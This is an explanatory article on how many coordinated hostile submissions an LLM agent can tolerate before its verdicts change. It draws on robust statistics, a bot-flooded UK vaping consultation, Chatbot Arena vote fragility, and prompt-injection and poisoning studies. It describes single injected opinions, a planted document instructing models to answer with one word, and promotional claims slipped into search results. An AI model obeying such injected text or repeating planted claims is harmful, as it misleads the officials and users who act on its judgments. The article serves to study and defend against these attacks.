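# How much coordinated junk input an LLM agent can absorb before its judgments shift

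## Agents that read submissions from strangers

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. An LLM agent is a system built around such a model, with some freedom to choose its next step and tools to carry it out, such as a web search or a file reader. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots, since most of them can now search the web. Much of what agents read comes from strangers, including product reviews, bug reports, comments on proposed laws and web pages. The agent turns this material into a judgment (a verdict, score, ranking or summary) that somebody acts on. One party with a stake in the outcome can submit many of these texts under different names, and the question is how many the agent can absorb before its judgment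 changes.

Each submission the agent reads counts as one item, whatever its form. An item is hostile if someone wrote or placed it to move the agent's judgment rather than to report a real view or experience. A hostile review can be polite, well spelled and even true, so content alone does not determine whether an item is hostile. The hostile share, ε, is the number of hostile items divided by the total number of items.

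The hostile share of an agent's input can have two quite different values. The agent first opens an inbox, queries a database or searches the web, and everything it could draw on makes up the pool. The pool is often too big for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The agent therefore selects some items, typically those that best match a query, and the model reads them along with the task instructions before writing its judgment. Suppose a shop holds 1,000 reviews of a kettle, 20 of them hostile, and an agent retrieves the ten that best match the question of whether it leaks. If the attacker wrote all 20 about leaks, five of the ten might well be hostile. The hostile share is then 2% in the pool and 50% in the context, so a figure for the agent's tolerance means little unless we know which share it refers to. Counting items also ignores their length.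 Some of the AI-aided letters that German social courts received ran to more than 4,000 pages, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Such a letter counts as one item but could fill a context window by itself.

### Consult and the Scottish consultation

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult to analyse public consultations. Consult is closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent that plans its own steps, but it is exposed in the same way because it turns thousands of texts from strangers into a ranking. Its first live use was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. That consultation drew more than 2,000 responses across six open questions, according to the UK government's May 2025 press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

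*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the tool. Consult uses topic modelling, which groups texts by subject, to draw up a long list of themes from all the responses to a question, then condenses it. Four Scottish officials reviewed the lists, asked for merges, splits and additions, and signed off the result. An LLM then assigned each response to one or more of the agreed themes, and the tool counted how often each theme came up. Because this was a trial, six officials also checked every assignment. They left the model's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed themes and wrongly assigned ones, averaged 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other.

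Policy officials care mostly about how themes rank, and the counts can be close. On the second question, Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. The reviewers' corrections reversed the order, with 329 for B and 250 for A. Makinson and colleagues treat shifts of this size as negligible, which is reasonable for ordinary error. But on Consult's count, an attacker could have put B on top by adding 42 responses that mentioned only theme B, about 2% of a pool of that size. The margin is the winning answer's lead among the honest items, and the flip share is the smallest hostile share that changes a particular decision. When the margin is small, the flip share is low, however good the tool is.

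Agreement with human readers does not protect against this. If Consult had sorted 42 planted responses exactly as an official would, its F1 score would have risen slightly and theme B would still have won. In a later consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 responses, Consult agreed with reviewers more closely than reviewers agreed with each other. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) gives a mean F1 score of 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The UK government therefore announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without anyone reviewing every response, although officials would still inspect the themes and the sorting in a dashboard. The government's July notice, *Consult* (2026), gives 2027 as the date for a rollout across government.

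### Honest volume and hostile volume

A surge of submissions may not be an attack. In the City of Sydney, the record for a single development application was 800 submissions until May 2026. Then the operators of a go-kart track with a threatened lease appealed for help on social media, and their supporters used AI to help send 3,682, almost all in favour. In *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, Scully and Henderson (2026) relay the operators' boast that these totalled 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. That is fewer than 100 words each, and many are presumably alike. But if each came from a real person who cares about the track, the council still received 3,682 honest submissions.

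Schmitz and colleagues call surges of this kind agentic flooding, which occurs when AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to strain it substantially. They scanned 13 domains of government in 12 countries and narrowed 2,288 candidate services to 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make submitting easier, a matching change in demand, and a public statement from an official or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Officials made that statement in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of cases, a person used a model to write legally sophisticated text with almost no effort and did the rest by hand. The dataset cannot show how common flooding is, or that AI caused any particular surge. Some of the request volumes began to climb before ChatGPT was released.

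Most of the cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith. Some involve cheating for personal gain, as when claimants in Brazil submitted AI-generated medical certificates to obtain disability benefit. A few are organised campaigns, including mass freedom-of-information requests and bulk challenges to voter registrations in the United States. All of these people use the same easily generated text, so fluency, length, repetition and sheer number are not reliable signs of hostility. Hostile and good-faith submissions differ in who is behind them, since a hundred names may belong to a hundred people or to one. Security researchers use the term Sybil attack when one party poses as many participants. Machines are also taking over the reading, and in 21 of the 84 cases governments responded to the flood by bringing in AI tools, for instance to gauge sentiment across large numbers of public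 comments.

### Three ways an item can move a judgment

A hostile item can act as an instruction. Somebody answering the consultation on cosmetic procedures might write, halfway down a paragraph, that the system must file every response under support for stricter licensing. If the model follows this text instead of treating it as data, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. The number of hostile items matters little in this kind of attack. One item in a thousand can decide the outcome if the injection works, and submitting a hundred copies of a failed injection may achieve nothing.

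A submission can also act as false evidence. A planted response might cite an invented inspection that found infections at a third of unlicensed clinics. The model accepts the claim and reaches the judgment that would be sensible if it were true, without following any instruction in the response. A single fabricated statistic could outweigh fifty sincere opinions, depending on how credible and relevant it looks.

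A submission may also contain no instruction or new fact and simply agree with a view, which raises a count or makes the view look widespread. One such submission has almost no effect unless the margin is very small, so an attacker needs many, and the natural quantity to measure is the hostile share of submissions.

One text can do all three jobs, and the design of the task determines which of them helps its author. In Consult's mapping stage, a false statistic gains its author little, because the model sorts responses by theme without assessing whether they are true. But an extra response adds directly to the count. Enough extra responses might also shape the list of themes, and the tool has little ability to repair a bad list later. In the Scottish trial, Consult applied the label "Other", meant for relevant reasons missing from the list, 47 times, while the reviewers applied it 793 times.

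Poisoning a model's training data is a different problem, because the attacker acts before the model is finished. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the training set contained.

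### Contamination models

Any claim about how much junk an agent can tolerate depends on an assumption about what the attacker can do. Statisticians formalize that assumption as a contamination model, which specifies how many items the attacker controls, whether those items are added to the honest ones or replace them, and what the attacker knows when writing them. The contamination model usually doesn't restrict what the hostile items contain, so they can include injected instructions. If an agent obeys the first injected instruction it reads, it can't tolerate even one item containing them.

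The statistician Peter Huber introduced the best-known version in 1964, as a random mixture:

observed items = (1 − ε) × honest source + ε × hostile source

Each item has probability ε of coming from a source the attacker chose, and otherwise comes from the honest source. For example, each new review on a site might have a one-in-four chance of being the work of a paid writer. Of 100 reviews, the paid writer would produce 25 on average, and usually between 16 and 34. The writer works from a fixed brief and does not react to what the real customers wrote.

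*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) defines the model of added items so that an attacker who faces n honest items may add a fixed number more, n × ε/(1 − ε). With 75 honest reviews and ε = 0.25, the attacker may add 25, for a total of 100. An open comment form fits this model because an attacker can submit anything but cannot change what others submitted.

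In the replacement model, the attacker changes εn of n items. If ε is 0.25 and n is 100, 25 honest items disappear. Someone with a moderator's powers could do this. It can also happen without any deletion, because the context window is limited. If an agent reads only the 100 best-matching reviews and the attacker gets 25 of their own into that list, 25 honest ones drop out. Adding items to the pool can therefore replace items in the context, though the attacker seldom gets to choose which honest ones are lost, so the damage is milder than in the worst case.

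Both attacks produce a hostile share of 25%. But suppose 72% of honest reviewers recommend a product and the agent reports the majority view.

| Items the agent reads | Recommend | Do not recommend | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 honest | 54 | 21 | +33 |
| 75 honest, 25 hostile added | 54 | 46 | +8 |
| 100 honest | 72 | 28 | +44 |
| 100, of which the attacker replaced 25 recommendations | 47 | 53 | −6 |

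The majority survives the addition but not the replacement, because adding an opposing item reduces its lead by one, while replacing a supporting item with an opposing one reduces it by two.

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove general versions of this for the simple task of deciding which of two known populations a set of items came from. If every item has a score between −1 and 1, an attacker who replaces a share ε of the items can move the average by at most 2ε. In the table, with recommendations scored as 1 and the rest as −1, replacement moves the average by exactly this limit, from 0.44 to −0.06. They also show that, up to a constant factor, a reliable decision requires no more items under replacement at share ε than under addition at share 2ε, and that in general the 2 cannot be made smaller. Removing honest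 items, for example by getting genuine reviews taken down, is nearly as harmful as adding the same share of false ones.

They also show that, for some pairs of populations, a test tuned to one hostile share does no better than guessing when the true share is only slightly higher, no matter how many items are collected. The test should therefore be tuned to a share somewhat above the estimate of ε.

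The number of junk items an attacker needs also depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose 75 honest reviewers split 30, 28 and 17 among three products, and the attacker wants to keep the first product from winning. An attacker who has read the reviews can back the second product and needs three items. An attacker who must choose a product before seeing the reviews, and chooses the third, needs 14. Researchers call the first attacker adaptive and the second oblivious. Product reviews and most bug trackers are public, so it is realistic to assume an adaptive attacker there. A consultation that publishes nothing until it closes at least hides the running count from attackers.

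In principle, a reader can cancel the advantage an attacker gets from seeing the honest submissions first by collecting a larger pool and running the same procedure on a random subsample of it. Blanc and colleagues proved that, when the attacker can only add items, the procedure then behaves almost as it would against an attacker who had committed in advance. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the result to removed items. For some procedures, however, the pool has to grow with the amount of information in each item, so it must be much larger for whole web pages than for star ratings. The theorems also assume that honest items are drawn independently from one population, which isn't true of comments from people who read and answer each other. Random subsampling also doesn't lower the hostile share, so if a quarter of the pool is hostile, about a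 quarter of what the model reads will be too.

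## How much junk the simplest counting rules can take

An average, a median or a vote can also turn a thousand reviews into one result, and we can calculate exactly how many hostile items each tolerates. We can therefore use them as benchmarks for an LLM doing the same job. If the model's verdict changes when 5% of the items are hostile, but a majority vote on the same items would have held until 30%, the model has introduced a weakness of its own. If the model's verdict withstands more hostile items than the vote, the model must be using something the vote ignores, such as the content of the items or its prior knowledge.

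### Means, trimmed means and medians

Statisticians describe the tolerance of such rules by the breakdown point, the smallest share of hostile items that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For a finite set of n items, the breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of items an attacker must replace, using any values, to move the estimate that far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the general idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the finite version to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s.

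Suppose ten users report how many minutes a website was down, and their answers average 10. An attacker who raises one answer by 10,000 raises the mean by 1,000, and can raise the mean by any other amount by raising that answer ten times as much. Because one item can move the mean by any amount, the mean's breakdown point is 1/n for a pool of n items, which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows.

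A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of items from each end before averaging. Suppose the agent drops the two highest and two lowest of the ten answers and averages the other six. Two hostile answers can't push that average outside the range of the honest answers. A hostile answer above that range survives only if the two answers trimmed from the top are at least as high, which means they are hostile too, making three in total. With three hostile answers, an enormous one can survive and raise the average without limit. In a large pool, the breakdown point is the fraction trimmed from each end.

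Trimming as much as possible leaves only the middle answer, or the middle two, and the result is the median. Six hostile answers out of 11 can break it, or five out of ten, and in a large pool the breakdown point is one half. Each of these rules breaks at the same hostile share whether the attacker adds answers or replaces them. With 100 honest answers, for example, an attacker has to add 100 hostile ones to break the median.

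These figures apply when each item has one number. When each item has several scores, rules such as the geometric median and Krum serve a similar purpose, but a tolerance of one half is not always attainable. Davies and Gather give the example of items split equally among the corners of an equilateral triangle. If a rule's result must follow every shift, rotation and stretch of the axes, symmetry forces it to return the centre. An attacker who moves one corner far away moves the centre too, so one third of the items is enough to shift the result.

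A robust average also doesn't guarantee a robust measure of disagreement. The usual robust measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the items from their own median. Davies and Gather give an example of 11 values, five of them identical, in which changing one other value to match those five makes this measure fall to zero, because more than half the values are then the same. Star ratings contain many identical values, so an agent that uses this measure to judge how far reviewers disagree might report a consensus that one hostile item created, even though moving the median rating would have taken several such items.

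### Ratings with a lowest and a highest value

A hostile reviewer can't give a kettle minus 10,000 stars. On a scale with two ends, an estimate breaks down when the attacker pushes it to one of them, and by that test the mean suddenly looks excellent. The average of a set of star ratings falls to one star only if every rating is one star, which an attacker who can only add reviews never achieves if a single honest reviewer liked the product better. But nobody needs to push the average that far to do harm, so the size of the shift is more informative here than the breakdown point:

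new mean = (1 − ε) × honest mean + ε × hostile mean

If 1,000 honest reviews average 4.2 stars and an attacker adds 250 one-star reviews, 20% of the reviews are hostile and the average falls to 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.56. This is the lowest average that 250 added reviews can produce.

The median of the 1,250 reviews lies between the 625th and the 626th, counting from the bottom. The hostile reviews account for 250 of the places below it, so those two are the 375th and 376th of the honest reviews. The attacker has moved the result from the middle of honest opinion to its 37.5th percentile. How many stars that costs depends on how the honest ratings are spread. Suppose the 1,000 honest reviews consist of 600 fives, 200 fours, 80 threes, 40 twos and 80 ones:

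| Rule | 1,000 honest reviews | With 250 one-star reviews added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.20 | 3.56 | −0.64 |
| Mean after trimming 20% from each end | 4.67 | 3.93 | −0.73 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The order is the reverse of what you would expect from the breakdown points. With 640 fives and the same average, the median would not have moved. If the honest reviews were 800 fives and 200 ones, which also average 4.2, the median would stay at five until about 600 hostile reviews had arrived, then drop straight to one. At that point, 37.5% of all reviews would be hostile and the mean would be 3.0.

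The median is much better than the mean for quantities without a natural limit, such as costs, delays or damages, where one absurd figure can ruin the mean. On a five-star scale, each hostile review shifts the mean slightly, while the median stays the same until enough of them accumulate, then jumps. It's hard to say which is safer without knowing how the result will be used. If an agent recommends any kettle that averages at least 4.0 stars, a small drop in the average can be enough to block the recommendation, and an attacker can cause it by adding only 67 one-star reviews to the 1,000 honest ones, a hostile share of 6.3%.

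### How the wording of the question sets the tolerance

An operator can make the same agent easier or harder to sway with junk by changing a few words of its instructions. An agent that correctly answers whether anyone has reported that a kettle leaks will switch from no to yes after a single hostile review, whether the pool contains ten reviews or ten million. One hostile review is also enough to switch its answer from yes to no if the question is whether everyone is satisfied.

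If the question is whether at least 50 people have reported a leak, the attacker has to supply however many reports are missing, which is 38 if 12 honest customers have complained. That number doesn't depend on the total number of reviews, so its share falls as the pool grows. The 38 fake reports are about 4% of the total when there are 1,000 honest reviews, and less than 0.04% when there are 100,000. An attack on a popular product therefore needs a smaller percentage of fake reports, although the work for the attacker is the same.

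Only questions about proportions, such as whether most reviewers report a leak, have a tolerance that grows with the pool. Suppose a share p of n honest reviewers supports the winning answer, with p above one half, and the attacker adds k reviews against it. The vote is tied when

pn = (1 − p)n + k, so k = (2p − 1)n

The hostile share is then k/(n + k), which simplifies to

flip share = 1 − 1/(2p)

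If the attacker can instead replace honest supporters with opponents, the vote ties at a share of p − ½, which is smaller unless the honest reviewers are unanimous.

| Honest support for the winning answer | Hostile items needed per 100 honest ones | Flip share if the attacker adds items | Flip share if the attacker replaces supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 | 2.0% | 1% |
| 55% | 10 | 9.1% | 5% |
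| 60% | 20 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 72% | 44 | 30.6% | 22% |
| 80% | 60 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 90% | 80 | 44.4% | 40% |
| 100% | 100 | 50.0% | 50% |

Raising the bar for a positive answer makes a false yes harder to create but a true yes easier to block. If the agent reports "yes" only when a share q of all items says so, and a share p of the honest items does, an attacker can block a true yes at a hostile share of 1 − q/p. With 80% honest support, that is 37.5% for a simple majority and 16.7% for a two-thirds rule. To create a false yes when 40% of honest items say yes, the attacker needs a hostile share of 16.7% to reach a majority and 44.4% to reach two thirds. An operator should therefore prefer a high bar only if false alarms are a greater concern than missed warnings.

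When there are more than two answers and the most popular one wins, the flip share depends on the winner's lead over the runner-up. If that lead is a share d of all honest items, the flip share is d/(1 + d), which matches the majority formula when there are only two answers. The formula also limits the damage an attacker can do. With a hostile share of ε, an attacker can only make an answer win if it trails the most popular honest answer by at most ε/(1 − ε) of the honest items. That means a gap of up to about two percentage points at a hostile share of 2%, and up to 25 points at 20%.

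This all assumes that the rule counts the whole pool. An agent that reads only a small sample will sometimes get the wrong answer even with no attacker. If 55% of a large honest population approves of a product and the agent reads 20 of their reviews at random, about one time in four it will see more negative reviews than positive ones.

### The UK vaping consultation of 2023

Somebody appears to have flooded a government consultation with automated responses. In late 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care ran an eight-week public consultation on tobacco sales, youth vaping and restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses, according to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The department judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them, excluded those, and analysed the remaining 27,921.

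Among the valid respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% agreed that there should be restrictions, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know. The "don't know" answers slightly change the flip share. Agreement falls to 50% of all answers when the hostile share reaches 37.2%, because 1 − 1/(2 × 0.796) = 0.372. Disagreement overtakes agreement at 38.1%, because agreement leads by 61.6 points among honest respondents. If we exclude the "don't know" answers, both thresholds become 38.7%. The department believed that the hostile share it had received was 76%, about twice any of these figures.

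Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later studied the episode in *Tobacco Control*, using a freedom-of-information request. They calculated that 81.3% would have appeared to disagree with the restrictions if the department had counted every response, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on their study. The published percentages give 80.7% if all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question, but answering was optional. The 81.3% figure fits if about 1,100 people skipped the question, or if about 200 skipped it and the calculation left out the "don't know" answers. The choice of denominator barely matters, because roughly 17,000 opposing responses would have overturned the result and the sender submitted more than five times as many.

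The flagged responses were crude. None contained free text, Bot Mutiny reports, and all but two answered only three questions. More than 99.9% of that group opposed the restrictions, and they reported hearing of the consultation through social media. The attack targeted only the tick-box count, so a model that read only the written comments would have missed it. Excluding the fraudulent responses "reversed the apparent balance of opinion", according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

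To support its claim that the responses came from bots, the department says that the data were incompatible with the route a person takes through the online form, and that many responses were duplicates sent at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. It has not disclosed its detection methods in detail. It also withheld the metadata that outsiders would need, so Maani and Gilmore could not verify the classification or say who was responsible. A single automated sender is the most natural explanation. But a campaign site that filled in forms for real supporters might leave some of the same traces, in which case the department would have thrown out real opinions along with the duplicates.

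The consultation also shows how much tolerance can vary within one pool of respondents. The table applies the lead formula to six of its questions. The figures in the last column are slight overestimates because they assume that all 27,921 valid respondents answered every question.

| Question | Leading answer | Runner-up | Flip share | Opposing responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict disposable vapes? | Yes, 79.6% | No, 18.0% | 38.1% | 17,200 |
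| Ban their sale and supply? | Yes, 69.0% | No, 26.2% | 30.0% | 12,000 |
| Never sell tobacco to anyone born from 2009 on? | Yes, 63.2% | No, 32.2% | 23.7% | 8,700 |
| How should the law restrict vape packaging? | Fully standardised, 46.1% | No child-friendly images, 35.8% | 9.3% | 2,900 |
| Include nicotine-free liquids in flavour limits? | No, 47.2% | Yes, 40.9% | 5.9% | 1,800 |
| Exempt specialist vape shops from display rules? | Yes, 48.5% | No, 46.1% | 2.3% | 670 |

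The sender targeted the result on this list that was hardest to overturn. To protect the result on disposable vapes, the department had to catch at least 81% of the 90,835 flagged responses. If the same number of responses had opposed the exemption for vape shops, it would have had to catch more than 99% of them. A single tolerance figure for the whole consultation would have hidden this difference from officials.

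### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Margins can be much smaller than 2%. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Companies use the resulting ranking to compare models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed which model came first. Deleting three changed which models made the top five. The data are old, since the two leading models were both versions of GPT-4.

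The site does not simply count wins. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method of ranking players who have not all met each other equally often. Every language model i gets a score θ, and the scores predict the results:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a model with a three-point lead has about a 95% chance. The fitting procedure chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Each vote moves a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. A loss to an equally rated model has a weight of 0.5, and a loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time has a weight of 0.95. Both votes that Huang and colleagues deleted were upsets, in which one of the GPT-4 versions lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

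Testing even every pair of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and refitted all the scores. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the method can miss some, so other rankings may be more fragile than they appear.

On Webdev Arena, a similar site for web design, removing 18 of 10,501 votes (0.17%) changed the top position. On Search Arena, it took 61 of 24,469 (0.25%). Replacing human voters with an LLM judge made no consistent difference. MT-bench was the most robust ranking, and changing its top position required removing 92 of 3,355 expert judgments (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions explain this. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the top two may have been further apart. The study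 finds that rankings are more sensitive when the margin between scores is smaller.

These experiments removed votes, but an outside attacker can usually only add them. The difference hardly matters in a simple two-way vote, because removing a vote for the leader and adding one for the runner-up both shrink the lead by one. For Chatbot Arena itself, Huang and colleagues cite an attack study by Rui Min and colleagues in which a few hundred injected votes among 1.7 million, about one in several thousand, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

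A user who picks the worse of two nearly equal models loses very little. The harm comes from the publicity and contracts that go to whichever model ranks first. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in MIT News' *Study* that a leader whose position depends on two or three votes can't be assumed to outperform the others in use. An attacker would have much less to gain from an agent that could report that two models are level than from one that must always name a winner.

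### When half of the items are hostile

None of the flip shares in this section exceeds one half, and a cleverer rule would not change that. Suppose an agent reads 200 reviews of a kettle, and 100 reviewers report a leak while the other 100 report that it has never leaked. The maker may have written the praise, or a competitor may have written the complaints, with the other half being honest in each case. The agent sees the same 200 texts in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the agent is then wrong half the time.

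Davies and Gather prove the corresponding limit for numerical estimates. Their proof covers any rule, such as the mean or median, for which adding the same number to every item adds that number to the result. An attacker might add a million to 50 of 100 honest answers. Subtracting a million from all 100 answers in this corrupted set returns those 50 to their honest values and leaves the other 50 a million too low. This second set also has 50 honest answers and 50 corrupted ones. The rule's results for the two sets differ by exactly a million, so at least one is at least half a million away from the honest result. The attacker could have picked any number in place of a million.

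Both arguments assume that the hostile items can pass for honest ones. An attacker who controls 70% of the items may still fail if the reader notices that the hostile ones all share a spelling mistake. An LLM can also use what it already knows to reject false claims, even if a thousand reviews say that a kettle boils water at 40 degrees. But people send agents to read reviews mainly to learn things the model doesn't know, such as whether this year's kettle leaks, and its general knowledge offers much less protection there.

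By the department's count, the hostile share of the vaping consultation was 76%, well past the limit. No rule could have recovered the public's view from the ticked boxes alone, because the same answers could have come from a public that overwhelmingly opposed the restrictions. The department relied instead on the route through the form, the timing and the IP addresses.

Without such information, a rule can still narrow down the possible answers. List-decodable estimation, which computer scientists developed for pools with a hostile majority, returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. If honest items make up a share α of the pool, an attacker can build rival groups of the same size, but at most 1/α separate groups will fit, including the honest one, so the list can be short. With 23.5% honest items, as in the consultation, at most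 four groups will fit.

The guarantee requires the honest items to lie reasonably close together. If their standard deviation is σ and their share of all items is α, the nearest candidate is typically within a small multiple of σ/√α of the honest average, so the guarantee weakens as the honest share falls. Four candidate prices could help an agent judge what a repair should cost, but the list is useless for a yes-or-no question because it would include both "most people agree" and "most people disagree".

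Choosing from the list often takes surprisingly little trustworthy information. Suppose the department had drawn 50 of the 118,756 responses at random and confirmed who sent each one. By its own later count, about 12 would have come from real people, and nine or ten of those would have favoured restricting disposable vapes.

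## Checking whether one hostile item is enough

Votes and medians can tolerate a large hostile share, but an LLM that obeys an instruction inside one comment has a breakdown point of 1/n, like the mean. An operator should therefore test single hostile items before testing volume, or the volume results will be hard to interpret. Suppose a tester makes 5%, then 10%, then 20% of the comments hostile, and the verdict changes every time. The agent may be weighing opinions, or it may have obeyed one comment and ignored the rest. If it obeyed one comment, halving the hostile share would do almost nothing, although it would help if the agent were weighing opinions.

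### One instruction among a few opinions

Some digital democracy projects use LLMs to write consensus statements, short texts meant to capture what a group of citizens agrees on. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one group member submitting a prompt injection. They used real opinions from a 2023 British experiment on topics such as the minimum wage and climate change, with three to six opinions on each question. They overwrote one opinion with an injected text and compared the model's new statement with the one it had written from the original opinions. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing or ambiguous. Any change of label counted as a successful attack, even one in the wrong direction. They compared 35,521 pairs of statements, all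 from cases where the original statement had matched the group's majority.

The injected texts used direct orders, claims that the group could never agree, false expert endorsements, emotional appeals or invented statistics. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed 35% to 52% of the statements, while emotional appeals and invented statistics changed 25% to 32%. All three models were small (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B). With Llama, the injected texts succeeded 26% to 39% of the time on most policy topics.

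The rates differed much more by political party. Gudiño and colleagues compared the shifts with the parties' 2024 manifestos to see which parties would have gained from them. For Llama, the success rate on this measure was between 41% and nearly 80% for Reform UK, the Conservatives and the Northern Irish unionist parties, and generally below 27% for the others. The other two models showed a similar divide.

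Some of these statements should have changed. If five people split three to two and an attacker replaces one of the three with an opposing text, the majority reverses, and an accurate summary should reverse too. The attacks worked particularly well in evenly balanced groups, but we would expect this whether the model obeyed the injected text or simply counted it as an opinion. A fairer test would compare the effect of each injection with that of an ordinary dissenting opinion in the same place.

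A second dataset, of statements by Swiss parliamentary candidates, gives cleaner evidence. The researchers combined the statements into groups of 5 to 40 from the same party. Single attacks still sometimes succeeded with more than 30 contributors. One ordinary dissenter would seldom tip a group that large, especially when its members share a party and probably agree on most questions.

The researchers then combined three defences. A separate model screened the opinions and replaced suspected injections with the label "Opinion Deleted". It caught 99.31% of the injected texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions. Another model reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, so the summarising model did not receive the original wording. Together, these two steps cut the success rate to between 1.8% and 11.8%. Further training, which rewarded statements that followed the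 majority, reduced it to between 0% and 1.9%. These success rates exclude ambiguous statements and are much higher when those are included. The injected texts had not been adapted to evade the filter, and Gudiño and colleagues expect more sophisticated attacks to expose new weaknesses.

### One document among millions

An attacker can do the same in a far larger pool, provided the agent's search returns the hostile item. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added one document to each of 11 collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. The added document contained an instruction to answer every question with the same word. Across 11 models, the instruction worked close to 100% of the time in many tests. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to steer.

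In the largest collection, the hostile item made up about 0.00001% of the pool. If the model read the five best matches, as in the study's retrieval tests, that item made up 20% of the context. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families and are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The results show how low an agent's tolerance can be, but they are a poor guide to how the best current models would behave.

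### Newer models resist most injections

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other content succeeded against its three GPT-5.6 models between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks typed directly by the user succeeded against one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of the time. In October, the company reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 2.87% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

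A failure rate of 3% is low for a single item, but an open comment form accepts as many as an attacker cares to send. A hundred differently worded injections are a hundred separate attempts. If each succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then

probability that at least one of k injections succeeds = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With s at 2.87%, ten injections have a 25% chance of producing at least one success, 24 have an even chance, and 100 have a 95% chance. The formula does not include the number of honest items, so this increase is not a response to volume, though it looks like one on a graph.

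Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist the next. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, working through a graphical interface without safeguards. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, as the formula assumes, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight.

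The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a developer's published rate may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it reads consultation responses. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. An operator who can't rule out an occasional successful attack can still limit the damage, for instance by having the model read each item separately.

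### One promotional line on Reddit

An injection filter has nothing to detect in a hostile item that contains only a false claim. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested such claims on deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with sources. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems. For each system and topic, they picked the page of user-written content, often a Reddit thread, that the searches returned most often. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to that page's entry in the search results. They changed the entry before it reached the agent and posted nothing online.

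| System | Runs in which the search returned the page | Reports naming the invention when it did | All reports naming the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The added words typically made up 0.1% to 3.1% of the text the searches returned. Surrounding the claim with more honest text did not stop the agents from repeating it. In a version with full Reddit threads and up to three altered pages, they still named the invention in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had received an altered page.

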